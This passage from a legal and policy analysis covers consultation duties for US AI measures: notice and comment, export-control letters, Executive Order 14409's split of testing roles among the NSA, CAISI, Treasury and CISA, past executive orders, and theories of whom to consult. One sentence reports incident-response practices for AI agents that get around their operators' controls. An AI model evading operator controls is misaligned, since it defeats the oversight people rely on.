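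An official can't be sure whether a formal finding of urgency will excuse the lack of a hearing. The safer course is to send the company the unclassified grounds and give it a day or two to answer. If there isn't time, the official should write down why, in terms specific to that company.

### Presidential acts

The APA applies to each "agency", and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't one. The Act doesn't mention the president, and the justices were unwilling to apply it to the head of a separate branch of government unless Congress had clearly said so. A president can therefore sign an executive order on AI without publishing a draft or taking comments, and a court can't review the order under the APA for poor reasoning. The Court added in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a claim that the president exceeded a statute isn't automatically a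 constitutional claim.

This protects the president much more than it protects the agencies that carry out the order. In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Eight agencies besides the Defense Department issued orders ending their use of it, most within hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held those agency orders unlawful, even though it rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no power to give the instruction.

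Presidents must also respect due process. After a presidential order blocked a company's purchase of four other companies, the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the buyer should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

Most modern executive orders end with a clause stating that the order creates no "right or benefit" that anyone can enforce against the government. Suppose an order with this clause requires one agency to consult another before deciding which models it covers, and the agency doesn't. The president can discipline the agency and Congress can question it, but a developer can't sue over the breach. The developer could still bring a due process claim over the same decision, because the clause can't cancel rights that come from a statute or the Constitution.

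### Export controls

In export control law, Congress required public comment in one section and removed the usual means of enforcing it in another.

The comment requirement is in 50 U.S.C. 4817, whose text FindLaw reproduces. The section requires the president, in coordination with the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to set up a continuing interagency process. The process must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain older controls don't already cover. It must "include a notice and comment period" and draw on public and classified information and on advisory committees. It must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

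The Commerce Secretary then imposes controls on technology "identified pursuant to" that process. The Secretary may publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The interim-control provision is one statutory basis for the is-informed letter, and Commerce cited it in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

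Read literally, this section has the government identify a technology, with public comment, before controlling it, so it would not support a letter about a technology that had never been through that process. The government could reasonably reply that Congress provided for interim controls, presumably because some dangers can't wait, and required a comment period for the process as a whole without saying that every technology needs one before any control begins. That reading is most convincing for a short control while the public process gets under way, and much less so if the control lasts for years and no comment period ever opens.

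The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts functions exercised under the same law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the rulemaking procedure in section 553, the provisions on hearings and licences, and the sections under which people normally sue agencies. It has two exceptions, and the more important one concerns civil penalties. The exemption doesn't cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request records, although the government can withhold classified material and much licensing information. Before amending the export regulations, the president must notify two congressional committees and explain the reasons. A letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations, so it probably doesn't trigger that duty.

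Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes is-informed letters as a way to avoid the delay of notice and comment. The APA also lets Commerce publish general export rules without taking comments, though Commerce sometimes takes them by choice. It issued the Biden administration's rule on the international spread of advanced AI as an interim final rule (Tech Policy Press, *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul*).

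Kessler told the House committee that the letters also don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions involve. Commerce has usually sent the letters about exports to specific Chinese buyers, often before a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### What a court can still enforce

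The exemption removes the APA's comment procedure, but section 4817 still requires a comment period. No provision fixes how long that period must last or requires the government to respond to comments, and nobody can sue under the APA if the government never holds one. A company can still argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave them.

This is a hard claim to win. FedEx tried after BIS charged it with 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to restricted buyers. FedEx argued that BIS was punishing it without proof that it knew what was in the parcels or who was getting them. Under the test in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022), such a claim succeeds only if Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review, there is no other way to get the claim reviewed, and the agency plainly broke a clear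 and mandatory limit in the statute. Ordinary mistakes about law or fact don't meet the third condition. FedEx met the first two conditions but not the third, so it lost.

Eleven days later a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, also lost. Commerce had restricted exports to it because of forced labour. The company pointed out that the provision on listing foreign companies refers to weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not to human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) answered that another provision lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the law, so the listing broke no clear prohibition. Katsas, who also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support such a claim. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that it has "strictly limited" this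 kind of review.

A developer could argue that a missing comment period broke the law, because Congress wrote that the process "shall" include one. But the government could cite the provision on interim controls, the "any other action" clause and judges' deference on national security. It would probably defeat a challenge to a first, temporary letter.

One limit in section 4817 looks more promising. The Secretary "may not control" under that section any technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as publications, among other things. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this as a limit on sanctions law that export regulations lack, but Congress included it in section 4817. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is unsettled, and a customer has raised the question in a lawsuit over the June 2026 letter.

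Constitutional claims also remain available. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case brought by a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak very clearly to bar them. A developer could therefore argue from *Hesai* that it should have seen the unclassified evidence before a letter took effect. Its position would be weaker than Hesai's because an is-informed letter is normally confidential, so it may not damage the company's reputation, and because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The developer's best reply would be that the letter disrupted existing business inside the United States, but no appeals court seems to have decided whether that is enough.

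### Genuine reasons

Where the APA does apply, an agency must explain its decisions, whether or not it had to take comments. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration's road safety agency had cancelled a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted that the belts would work. The Supreme Court held the decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must consider the important parts of the problem and connect the evidence to its choice. In practice, this duty gives consultation much of its legal force, because an agency that ignores a serious point in the comments gives its opponents an argument to use in court.

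The reasons an agency gives for a decision must also be its real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The record showed that the Commerce Secretary had decided to add the question before looking for a justification. The Supreme Court found the explanation contrived and sent the decision back.

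In California, both cases counted against the Defense Department. Its staff wrote the factual case against Anthropic one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The day after the department finalised the designation, the official who had called Anthropic a hostile company emailed to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government argued that a minister may start with a preference. The judge agreed that this can be lawful, but contrasted the department's conduct with an earlier case in which the agency had taken six weeks to reconsider.

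Export controls are not subject to this review because the duty comes from the APA, which does not cover them. An official using them would still be wise to write down genuine reasons, since a court hearing a due process claim will want to know what the company should have had the chance to answer.

### Advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group that includes people from outside the government to get the group's collective advice. The agency must then give the committee a charter and a fairly balanced membership, announce meetings in advance, hold them in public and keep minutes. It can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but has to give its reasons.

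The Act doesn't cover meetings among federal officials, and generally doesn't cover a call to one company or a gathering where each guest gives only a personal view. This gives officials an odd incentive to phone the same three executives separately, which involves no paperwork, rather than form a balanced panel of developers, security researchers and consumer groups, which involves a good deal.

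Congress can loosen the rules for advisory committees. It directed the advisory committee on emerging technology to advise the interagency process under section 4817, and exempted it from having to meet in public and release its papers. The committee must still announce its meetings and keep its membership balanced. At least half of its members should hold security clearances so that they can see classified evidence. This seems a sensible model for frontier AI, where outside experts may be unable to help the government if they can't see the test results.

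### The English approach

English law bases its consultation requirements on fairness rather than on the type of measure. The four requirements, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in the Haringey case, are called the Gunning principles after a 1985 dispute about school closures in the London borough of Brent. If the government proposed a 30-day wait on new models, it would have to explain the danger and ask for views while it could still choose 10 days or no delay. It might also have to describe the options it had rejected. People must have adequate time to reply, but the principles set no fixed number of days because what is adequate depends on the subject and the urgency. The decision-maker must then read the responses, or a fair summary of them, with an open mind.

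But there is no general duty to consult. In 2014 distant relatives of Richard III argued that the government should have consulted widely before letting archaeologists rebury the king in Leicester. The High Court disagreed. It said the duty arises when a statute requires consultation, when a public body has promised it, when there is an established practice of it, or, exceptionally, when failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. A public body that chooses to consult when it doesn't have to must still do it properly.

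A government that promises to consult can therefore lose in court if it does not do so properly. The British government said in 2003 that it would hold the "fullest public consultation" before deciding to build new nuclear power stations, and Greenpeace won a case in 2007 because the consultation that followed was inadequate. A minister who promises to consult developers on every new AI test may create a duty that no statute imposes.

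National security can override a duty to consult. Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, without consulting staff. In 1984 the House of Lords accepted that past practice would normally have entitled staff to consultation, but the judges let the ban stand because the government had given evidence that consulting might provoke the disruption it feared. As in *Hesai*, the judges wanted evidence about the particular danger, though they were easier to satisfy than the court in that case.

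### Minimum consultation by type of measure

| Measure | Legal minimum |
|---|---|
| Binding rule for all developers | Publish the proposal, take written comments, answer the significant ones and normally wait 30 days |
| Binding rule with good cause to skip comment | None beforehand, but publish the finding and its reasons |
| Rule that directly involves a military or foreign affairs function | None under the APA |
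| Guidance, or a scheme that companies can really refuse | None |
| Order against one company | Consult anyone the statute names; show the company the unclassified grounds and take its reply first, unless a specific urgent need prevents it |
| Executive order | None under the APA; follow any steps in the statute the president relies on; hear a company before taking its property or liberty |
| General export rule | Notify two congressional committees in advance |
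| Control on an emerging technology under section 4817 | Run the interagency process with its comment period; an interim control may be able to come first |
| Is-informed letter | No public comment and, according to BIS, no formal sign-off from other departments; the company's right to a hearing is unsettled |
| Collective advice from a group with outside members | Balanced membership, advance notice and open meetings, unless an exemption applies |
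| Decision by an English public body | None by default; all four Gunning principles once a duty arises or the body chooses to consult |

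## Consulting the relevant agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require departments to consult each other, and a president can sign an executive order without consulting any of them. Most presidents consult them anyway, because no department knows enough to get a complicated order right alone. An official planning a 30-day delay for dangerous models has to decide which agencies to consult and how much say to give them.

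### What makes an agency relevant

An agency has a claim to be consulted if it holds a legal power that the decision depends on, has relevant technical knowledge, would have to carry out the decision, or is responsible for the people the decision affects. For the 30-day delay, BIS has the power over exports, while the NSA and CAISI know how to test models. CISA would probably spend the 30 days helping hospitals and utilities fix their software, and the Treasury is responsible for the banks.

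Officials should check all four grounds, because they can easily remember the agencies with power or knowledge but forget the one that will do the work. For example, in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

The grounds also help to settle arguments about which agencies to consult. When a draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury a leading role in fixing software flaws, someone in the tech industry asked what expertise it had, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Treasury's claim rests mostly on its responsibility for the financial system. But the signed order also aims to protect rural hospitals and local utilities, and it doesn't name the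 health department or the Energy Department.

### From draft to signature

The interagency process is the set of meetings, circulated drafts and clearances through which departments comment on one another's proposals. For an executive order on a security matter, it traditionally runs like this:

1. A department or a White House office writes a draft, usually after informal talks with the agencies it expects to involve.
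2. Under an order that President Kennedy signed in 1962, the drafters send the text to the president's budget office with a letter explaining its purpose and effects. The budget office circulates it, and departments reply with comments and often with rival wording.
3. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel checks the draft for "form and legality". Its answer can be a long memorandum or a single sentence.
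4. If departments still disagree, the dispute goes to committees of the National Security Council. The departments' second-ranking officials, the deputies, meet first. Whatever they can't settle goes to the principals, who are the Cabinet secretaries themselves, and then to the president.
5. White House lawyers and the staff secretary, who manages the president's paperwork, clear the final text, and the president signs it.

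A president can skip any of these steps. Kennedy's order binds only people who work for the president, and an outsider can't enforce it in court.

### What "consultation" and "coordination" require

An official with a right to be consulted can't block a decision, but a court may enforce the right if Congress created it. Congress told the Energy Department to study congestion on the electricity grid in consultation with the affected states, and the department invited comments from everybody. A federal appeals court threw out the study in 2011. It held that consulting the states meant exchanging information with them before reaching a conclusion, and that a general invitation to comment wasn't enough.

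"In coordination with" suggests that agencies work together more closely, sharing drafts and fitting their actions together. A lead agency that goes ahead over a serious objection has arguably not coordinated. But the phrase doesn't clearly give anyone a veto, and American military doctrine defines "coordinating authority" as the power to require consultation but not to compel agreement.

A deadline for showing an agency the draft and a named person to settle disagreements would probably help the agency more than stronger wording about its role. Executive Order 14409 ends with the usual clause saying that it creates no enforceable rights, so an agency that the others leave out can complain only to the White House.

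### The division of roles in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to build a testing scheme for frontier models. A related clause in section 2 sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

| Task | Who leads or decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director (on behalf of the White House chief of staff), the science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
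| Make the determination on covered models | The NSA Director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA Director and other Defense Department officials, "as appropriate" |
| Choose the trusted partners that get early access | The government together with developers | Nobody further |
| Run the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA |

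The lead agencies must also coordinate with others "as appropriate" on the tests and the framework, which leaves them to decide who else is relevant.

Commerce therefore has a right to comment on how the tests work, and the Treasury helps to design them, but neither has a named role in deciding which models they cover. The clearinghouse clause does not mention NIST, although NIST already runs the National Vulnerability Database, the government's main catalogue of software flaws. Sara Ann Brackett, one of the experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, expects the clearinghouse to add to an unresolved overlap between CISA and NIST.

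The order's most important sentence is ambiguous. The order tells the three lead agencies to "determine the threshold" for a covered model, then adds that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA Director. This could mean the Director sets the threshold or that he applies it to each model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) took it to mean that the NSA defines the category. Budd (2026), a Republican senator writing to the White House, thought that the agencies jointly set the threshold and that the Director decides when to share assessments with developers. If the Director sets the threshold himself, CISA has only a right to be consulted on it, and the Treasury has no such right.

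### The cancelled signing

These roles came out of a dispute that lasted most of May 2026. The National Cyber Director had proposed a centre for evaluating models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*), and Commerce officials resisted (Defense One, 2026). One person described the argument as a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). In the same weeks CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials told it to take the announcement down.

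President Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Axios reported that he had spoken with his adviser David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared for America's lead over China. Some sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives couldn't come, and both accounts may be true.

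A president is entitled to change his mind about a draft his agencies have finished. But if he does so after a night of phone calls, the agencies may never learn which objection persuaded him, and so can't answer it. In this case, two of the callers also ran companies whose models the order might cover.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that was almost the same as the May draft. The draft let the government see a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. BGR, a lobbying firm that compared the texts, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*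 (2026) points out that the May draft already had this clause.

The other notable change concerned Commerce. In May the lead agencies had to consult the director of NIST, and in June this became the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director. The technical advice would presumably come from the same people, but a Cabinet secretary can take an objection to the principals or the president, which the head of a standards agency can rarely do. The change gave Commerce more influence over the design of the tests but still no say in the NSA Director's determination.

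### The NSA and CAISI

The order doesn't mention CAISI, which takes part only because it belongs to NIST. About a week after the signing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The article also reports that some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had assigned a new group the work CAISI already does.

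Outside critics made the same complaint about duplication. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House science official, warned that companies wouldn't know which agency to deal with about what. Others objected more to the secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that the order gives the most consequential judgments to an agency whose culture depends on secrecy, without requiring even an unclassified summary for Congress. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, noted that most AI company staff have no security clearance. If the threshold is classified, researchers may not know whether the model they are training is over it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute told developers, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense,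 that they could decline the program but not the label.

The NSA also has its own interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Jen Roberts, another of the Atlantic Council experts who contributed to deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, sees this as a benefit because testing each model early would give the government an intelligence advantage. Early testing could also tempt the agency to keep quiet about flaws that a model finds. The government handles this conflict for ordinary software flaws through a board of several departments, including Commerce and the Treasury, which decides whether to disclose the flaws that agencies know about. A similar arrangement for frontier models would let the civilian departments take part in decisions instead of only commenting on them.

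There is still a good case for the NSA. It specializes in hacking and had already been testing Mythos. In his letter asking the White House to protect CAISI, Budd also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise." Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models, though he wanted Commerce involved too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Even Hickok accepts that a published benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. CAISI is tiny by comparison, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

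These are strong reasons for the NSA to lead the tests of hacking ability, but much weaker reasons to give CAISI only a minor role. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that by May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that its agreements with developers allowed for testing in classified settings with experts from other agencies. CAISI can therefore do classified work even though it is a civilian agency. Uren adds that developers also worry about chemical and biological weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. That matters less while the order covers only cyber capabilities, but it would matter a great deal if the government extended the order.

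The White House answered the critics by calling its AI policy a "whole-of-government effort" in which the agencies work closely together. Some evidence supports this. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly wrote and issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls.

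But by November CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing its research. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, had asked the Commerce Secretary about both problems in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring CAISI money and influence. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

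An agency in CAISI's position can still comment on a draft but will struggle to resist it. Outsiders can't tell how much its comments changed the framework, because the White House finalised the text in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The two travel bans

The 2017 travel ban is a better-documented example of what happens when a president acts without consulting the relevant agencies. On Friday, January 27, a week into his first term, President Trump signed an order that took effect immediately and suspended entry for 90 days for most nationals of seven mainly Muslim countries.

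The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later interviewed more than 160 people about that weekend. Its report, *DHS Implementation of Executive Order #13769* (2018), found that the department had no opportunity to give expert input on the draft. The secretary saw two versions that week, but the acting general counsel saw one only about an hour before the signing. Customs and Border Protection, which had to enforce the ban at airports, got its fullest advance summary from congressional staff.

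Nobody had settled whether the ban applied to green card holders, who are permanent residents of the United States. European Union diplomats had emailed the border agency the day before to ask about dual citizens. Officials made up the rules on conference calls while travellers were already in the air, and the White House didn't exempt green card holders until the following week. The agency processed 1,976 travellers under the order and admitted 1,784 of them. The inspector general found no evidence that the extra procedures alone had caught anyone with links to terrorism. A federal judge halted the ban on February 3.

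The Office of Legal Counsel had reviewed the draft and approved it "with respect to form and legality", but its memorandum didn't discuss the due process rights of green card holders. Homeland Security officials then took this narrow approval to mean that they had to enforce the order unless a court stopped them.

Trump defended the order's suddenness on Twitter, arguing that dangerous people would have rushed into the country if given a week's notice. His argument supports keeping the order from the public, but it is a poor reason not to warn the border agency. In any case, the news site Vox had published a draft two days before the signing.

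The administration developed the later version quite differently. Homeland Security worked with the State Department and the intelligence agencies to decide what information foreign governments should share about travellers. It assessed nearly 200 countries against that baseline and gave those that fell short 50 days to improve. The acting secretary then recommended restrictions, and Trump imposed them on eight countries in September 2017.

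The Supreme Court upheld this version five to four in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). Chief Justice John Roberts relied heavily on the review, observing that the new proclamation described the agencies' work in more detail than any earlier order under the same power. The proclamation also differed in substance from the January order, for instance by exempting green card holders, so the review was not the only reason it survived. But the review gave the government a record to defend, which it had lacked in January.

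Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the review couldn't cleanse a policy that began as a campaign promise to keep Muslims out. The government had refused to disclose the agencies' report, which was only 17 pages long, and she doubted that so short a document contained a serious analysis of so many countries. Roberts replied that length is a poor measure of a report's substance or the work behind it. The agencies had also departed from their own baseline, since Somalia faced restrictions despite meeting it and Iraq was exempted although it fell short. Roberts accepted the explanation that each country had its own circumstances.

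Sotomayor's dissent is a useful warning, even for someone who agrees with the majority, that a review can be long, involve several departments and still have no real chance of changing the result. Because the report was secret, nobody outside the government could check whether the agencies had been free to recommend no ban at all.

### The military commissions order

On November 13, 2001, President George W. Bush signed an order allowing the military to try foreign terrorism suspects before special commissions. Barton Gellman and Jo Becker of the Washington Post reported in 2007 that a few lawyers close to Vice President Dick Cheney wrote the order while an interagency group was still working on options. Cheney reportedly took it to a private lunch with Bush, who signed it the same day. Secretary of State Colin Powell and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, reportedly learned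 of it only afterwards. The military's senior lawyers had little chance to influence it.

The order's defenders could point to the emergency after September 11, and to a similar order by Franklin Roosevelt that the Supreme Court had upheld in 1942. But nine weeks had passed since the attacks, which was long enough to ask the Secretary of State. Skipping that consultation also saved no time, because the commissions had not completed any trials by June 2006, when the Supreme Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that their procedures violated military law and the Geneva Conventions.

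The Pentagon's uniformed lawyers and the State Department know a great deal about military law and the Geneva Conventions. A wider review might have ended with the same order, because the drafters held firm views about presidential power, but Bush would at least have heard the objection in 2001, when the problem was easy to fix.

### Veto, formality and the limits of review

Agencies are good at catching mistakes such as an order that nobody knows how to carry out, a conflict with another department's law, or a new body that repeats an old one's work. But drafters have to ask them specific questions, because a general request for comments often produces none. In January 2017, the border agency could have given a much more useful answer if someone had asked what its officers would do when the next flight landed.

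Review turns into a veto when one agency's silence or disagreement is enough to stop a draft. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* blamed a three-way fight between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry aides for paralysing federal AI policy in May 2026. Raul Brens Jr., writing for the Atlantic Council, counted about two months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and a coordinated government response. The usual remedy is a short deadline, after which the drafters treat silence as agreement and send unresolved disputes to the deputies. Where a mistake would be very hard to undo, it may be worth giving an agency a veto, but then the order should explicitly require that agency's concurrence.

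The opposite failure is a review that can't change anything. A president or minister may already have announced the decision, as Secretary Hegseth had before his staff wrote the case against Anthropic. Or the reviewers may get only an hour, or be allowed to comment only on the drafting. A brief written record of each agency's main objection and the reply to it makes this harder to hide. It also helps later reviewers see how much the agencies' work mattered, which they otherwise have to guess, as the justices did in *Trump v. Hawaii*.

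Even an honest agency review has limits. Agencies can't give a president powers that Congress has withheld. They all answer to the same president, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, especially if the president has recently fired an official for being difficult. They may also all lack a fact that only the company knows, as the Defense Department did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

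## Deciding which outside parties to consult

Suppose foreign hackers have been using an American frontier model to break into hospital networks, and the US government wants to stop anyone abroad from using it. Once the agencies have commented, officials have to decide which outsiders to consult. The developer is an obvious choice, but the ban would also affect others. A clinic in Kenya may rely on the model to read scans, an American company may run it for staff in Dublin, and a rival developer may hope to win the foreign customers.

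Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who may take part in a democratic decision. Most of them are thinking of voting rather than consultation, but their answers still help in deciding whom to consult.

### Everyone the decision affects

The broadest answer is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Roman law. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle available, but almost immediately listed its awkward implications. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

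In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle does lead that far. Officials can't know whom a decision will affect until they know what they will decide, and that depends partly on who takes part. To avoid this circularity, the principle has to cover everyone whom any of the options might affect. The Kenyan clinic therefore has a claim even if officials end up leaving foreign access alone. Choosing which options to consider also affects people, since officials could have considered restricting domestic users as well, or asking other governments to arrest the hackers. So the principle has to cover every interest that any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. Goodin concluded that nearly everyone should have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

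Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts this result as an ideal but concedes that it may be politically impossible. He thinks including too many people does little harm, because voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. This argument doesn't apply to consultation, because an official has to read a comment to find out that it's irrelevant.

Goodin's point about guardians applies better here. His principle concerns affected interests, so when people can't speak for themselves, a guardian close to them can represent them. Goodin is thinking of children and future generations, but an official with a week to decide could treat an association of African hospitals as a similar kind of guardian.

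Fung and Gray also describe less ambitious uses of the principle. Influence can mean a chance to speak, or just a legal requirement that officials examine how a decision affects a group. The principle can also work as a "tripwire", so that if a decision hurts people who have no means of influencing it, somebody should look into why. This is probably its best use here, because officials can consider everyone the ban might hurt without inviting them all to comment.

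### Only those the decision binds

On a narrower view, only people subjected to a decision have a claim to take part in it. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. One gives a claim to anyone the decision legally binds, and the other to anyone who can be coerced by the state that carries it out. Both appeal to the idea of self-government, that people who must obey a law should help make it.

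Under either version, the developer has a claim to be heard on the ban, as do the cloud companies and resellers that would face penalties for supplying the model. The Kenyan clinic loses a useful tool but has no new duty, so it has no claim. It would have one if the order also barred foreigners from using the model through an American account.

Goodin objects that many states claim the power to bind people anywhere on earth, so this rule could expand as far as the first one. Andrić replies that a state can avoid the problem by not making such laws. If it governs foreigners without giving them a say, that is a real democratic loss, although other aims may justify it. His reply fits export controls well, since American rules often bind foreigners who pass on American technology.

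Andrić rejects the principle anyway, because of cases like that of Lazyland, an imaginary country that saves effort by giving legal force to all the traffic laws of its neighbour, Bureaucracia. A new speed limit in Bureaucracia then binds the Lazylanders, but Bureaucracia hardly owes them a vote on it. Similarly, if Canada automatically adopted the American list of restricted models, Canadian companies should complain to the Canadian government. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) also finds serious problems with the principle, but proposes treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

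Being bound by a decision is a good reason for a party to get a hearing, but it is a poor test for officials deciding who else to consult. The test mainly covers companies that could bring a due process claim, and it leaves out hospitals that hackers are attacking.

### More say for those with more at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving each person power in proportion to their stake in a decision. They define a stake as how much a person's flourishing depends on which option is chosen, so a large sum of money or strong feelings alone don't give someone a large stake. They argue that letting people who are barely affected outvote those with a lot to lose is disrespectful, and that proportional power gives people more control over their own lives.

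They also offer a short theorem. Let I<sub>i</sub>(x) be how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that gives more weight to gains for the badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person votes for the option that is better for them, with weight |f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|. Then x beats y exactly when the total of f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) over everyone is higher than the total of f(I<sub>i</sub>(y)). Ignoring f for simplicity, suppose a ban makes four people better off by 1 each and a fifth person worse off by 6. The ban wins four to one with equal votes but loses six to four with weighted votes, which reflects that it does more harm than good overall.

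The theorem assumes that people vote according to their interests and that someone has already measured the stakes. Officials usually have to consult people to find out what the stakes are, so they can't use exact weights to decide whom to consult.

Giving people more influence when they have more at stake could favour the rich, who have more property and investments. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, reply that the strength of an interest doesn't depend only on the money involved. A few poor people who stand to lose a place central to their way of life may have a stronger claim than a billionaire with an investment there. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. Angell and Huseby reject this,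 but it has some appeal for consultation, where a large company can attend every meeting without having to choose between them.

Applied to the ban, the rules give quite different lists:

| Rule | Who has a claim to be heard |
|---|---|
| Everyone affected, in Goodin's version | Practically everyone in the world |
| Everyone affected, used as a tripwire | Nobody automatically, but officials look into groups that the ban would hurt and that have no other influence, such as foreign clinics |
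| Those subjected to the decision | The developer and the firms that supply its model; foreign users only if the order gives them duties |
| Weighted by stake | Anyone with something to lose, but mainly the hospitals under attack, foreign users with no substitute, and the developer |

It seems reasonable to combine them. Officials could consult everyone the ban binds, use the tripwire to check for people they have missed, and spend most of their remaining effort on those with the largest stakes.

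### What each party knows and wants

These rules are about what officials owe people. Officials also consult outsiders to learn from them, so it can be worth calling a professor who studies how users get around safeguards, even if the ban doesn't affect her.

| Party | What it knows | What it stands to gain | What officials lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | How they trained the model, what their own tests found, who uses it | Quick releases, light duties, rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet | Basic facts about the model, and a warning if an order is impossible to carry out |
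| Small and open-weight developers (which let anyone download their models) | What a rule costs a firm with no legal department; how easily users can switch to a downloadable model | Exemptions, and the access that the leading firms get | The people most likely to notice that a rule protects the leaders |
| Business customers and infrastructure operators | Which services depend on the model; how long a hospital or power company needs to repair its software | Uninterrupted service, early access to defensive tools | Knowledge of what stops working when the model does |
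| Independent researchers | Ways round the safeguards, and gaps in the developers' tests | Access to models, grants, publications | A check on the developer's evidence |
| Workers | At developers, warnings that managers ignored; elsewhere, how employers really use the model | Protection for whistleblowers, job security | Bad news that executives leave out |
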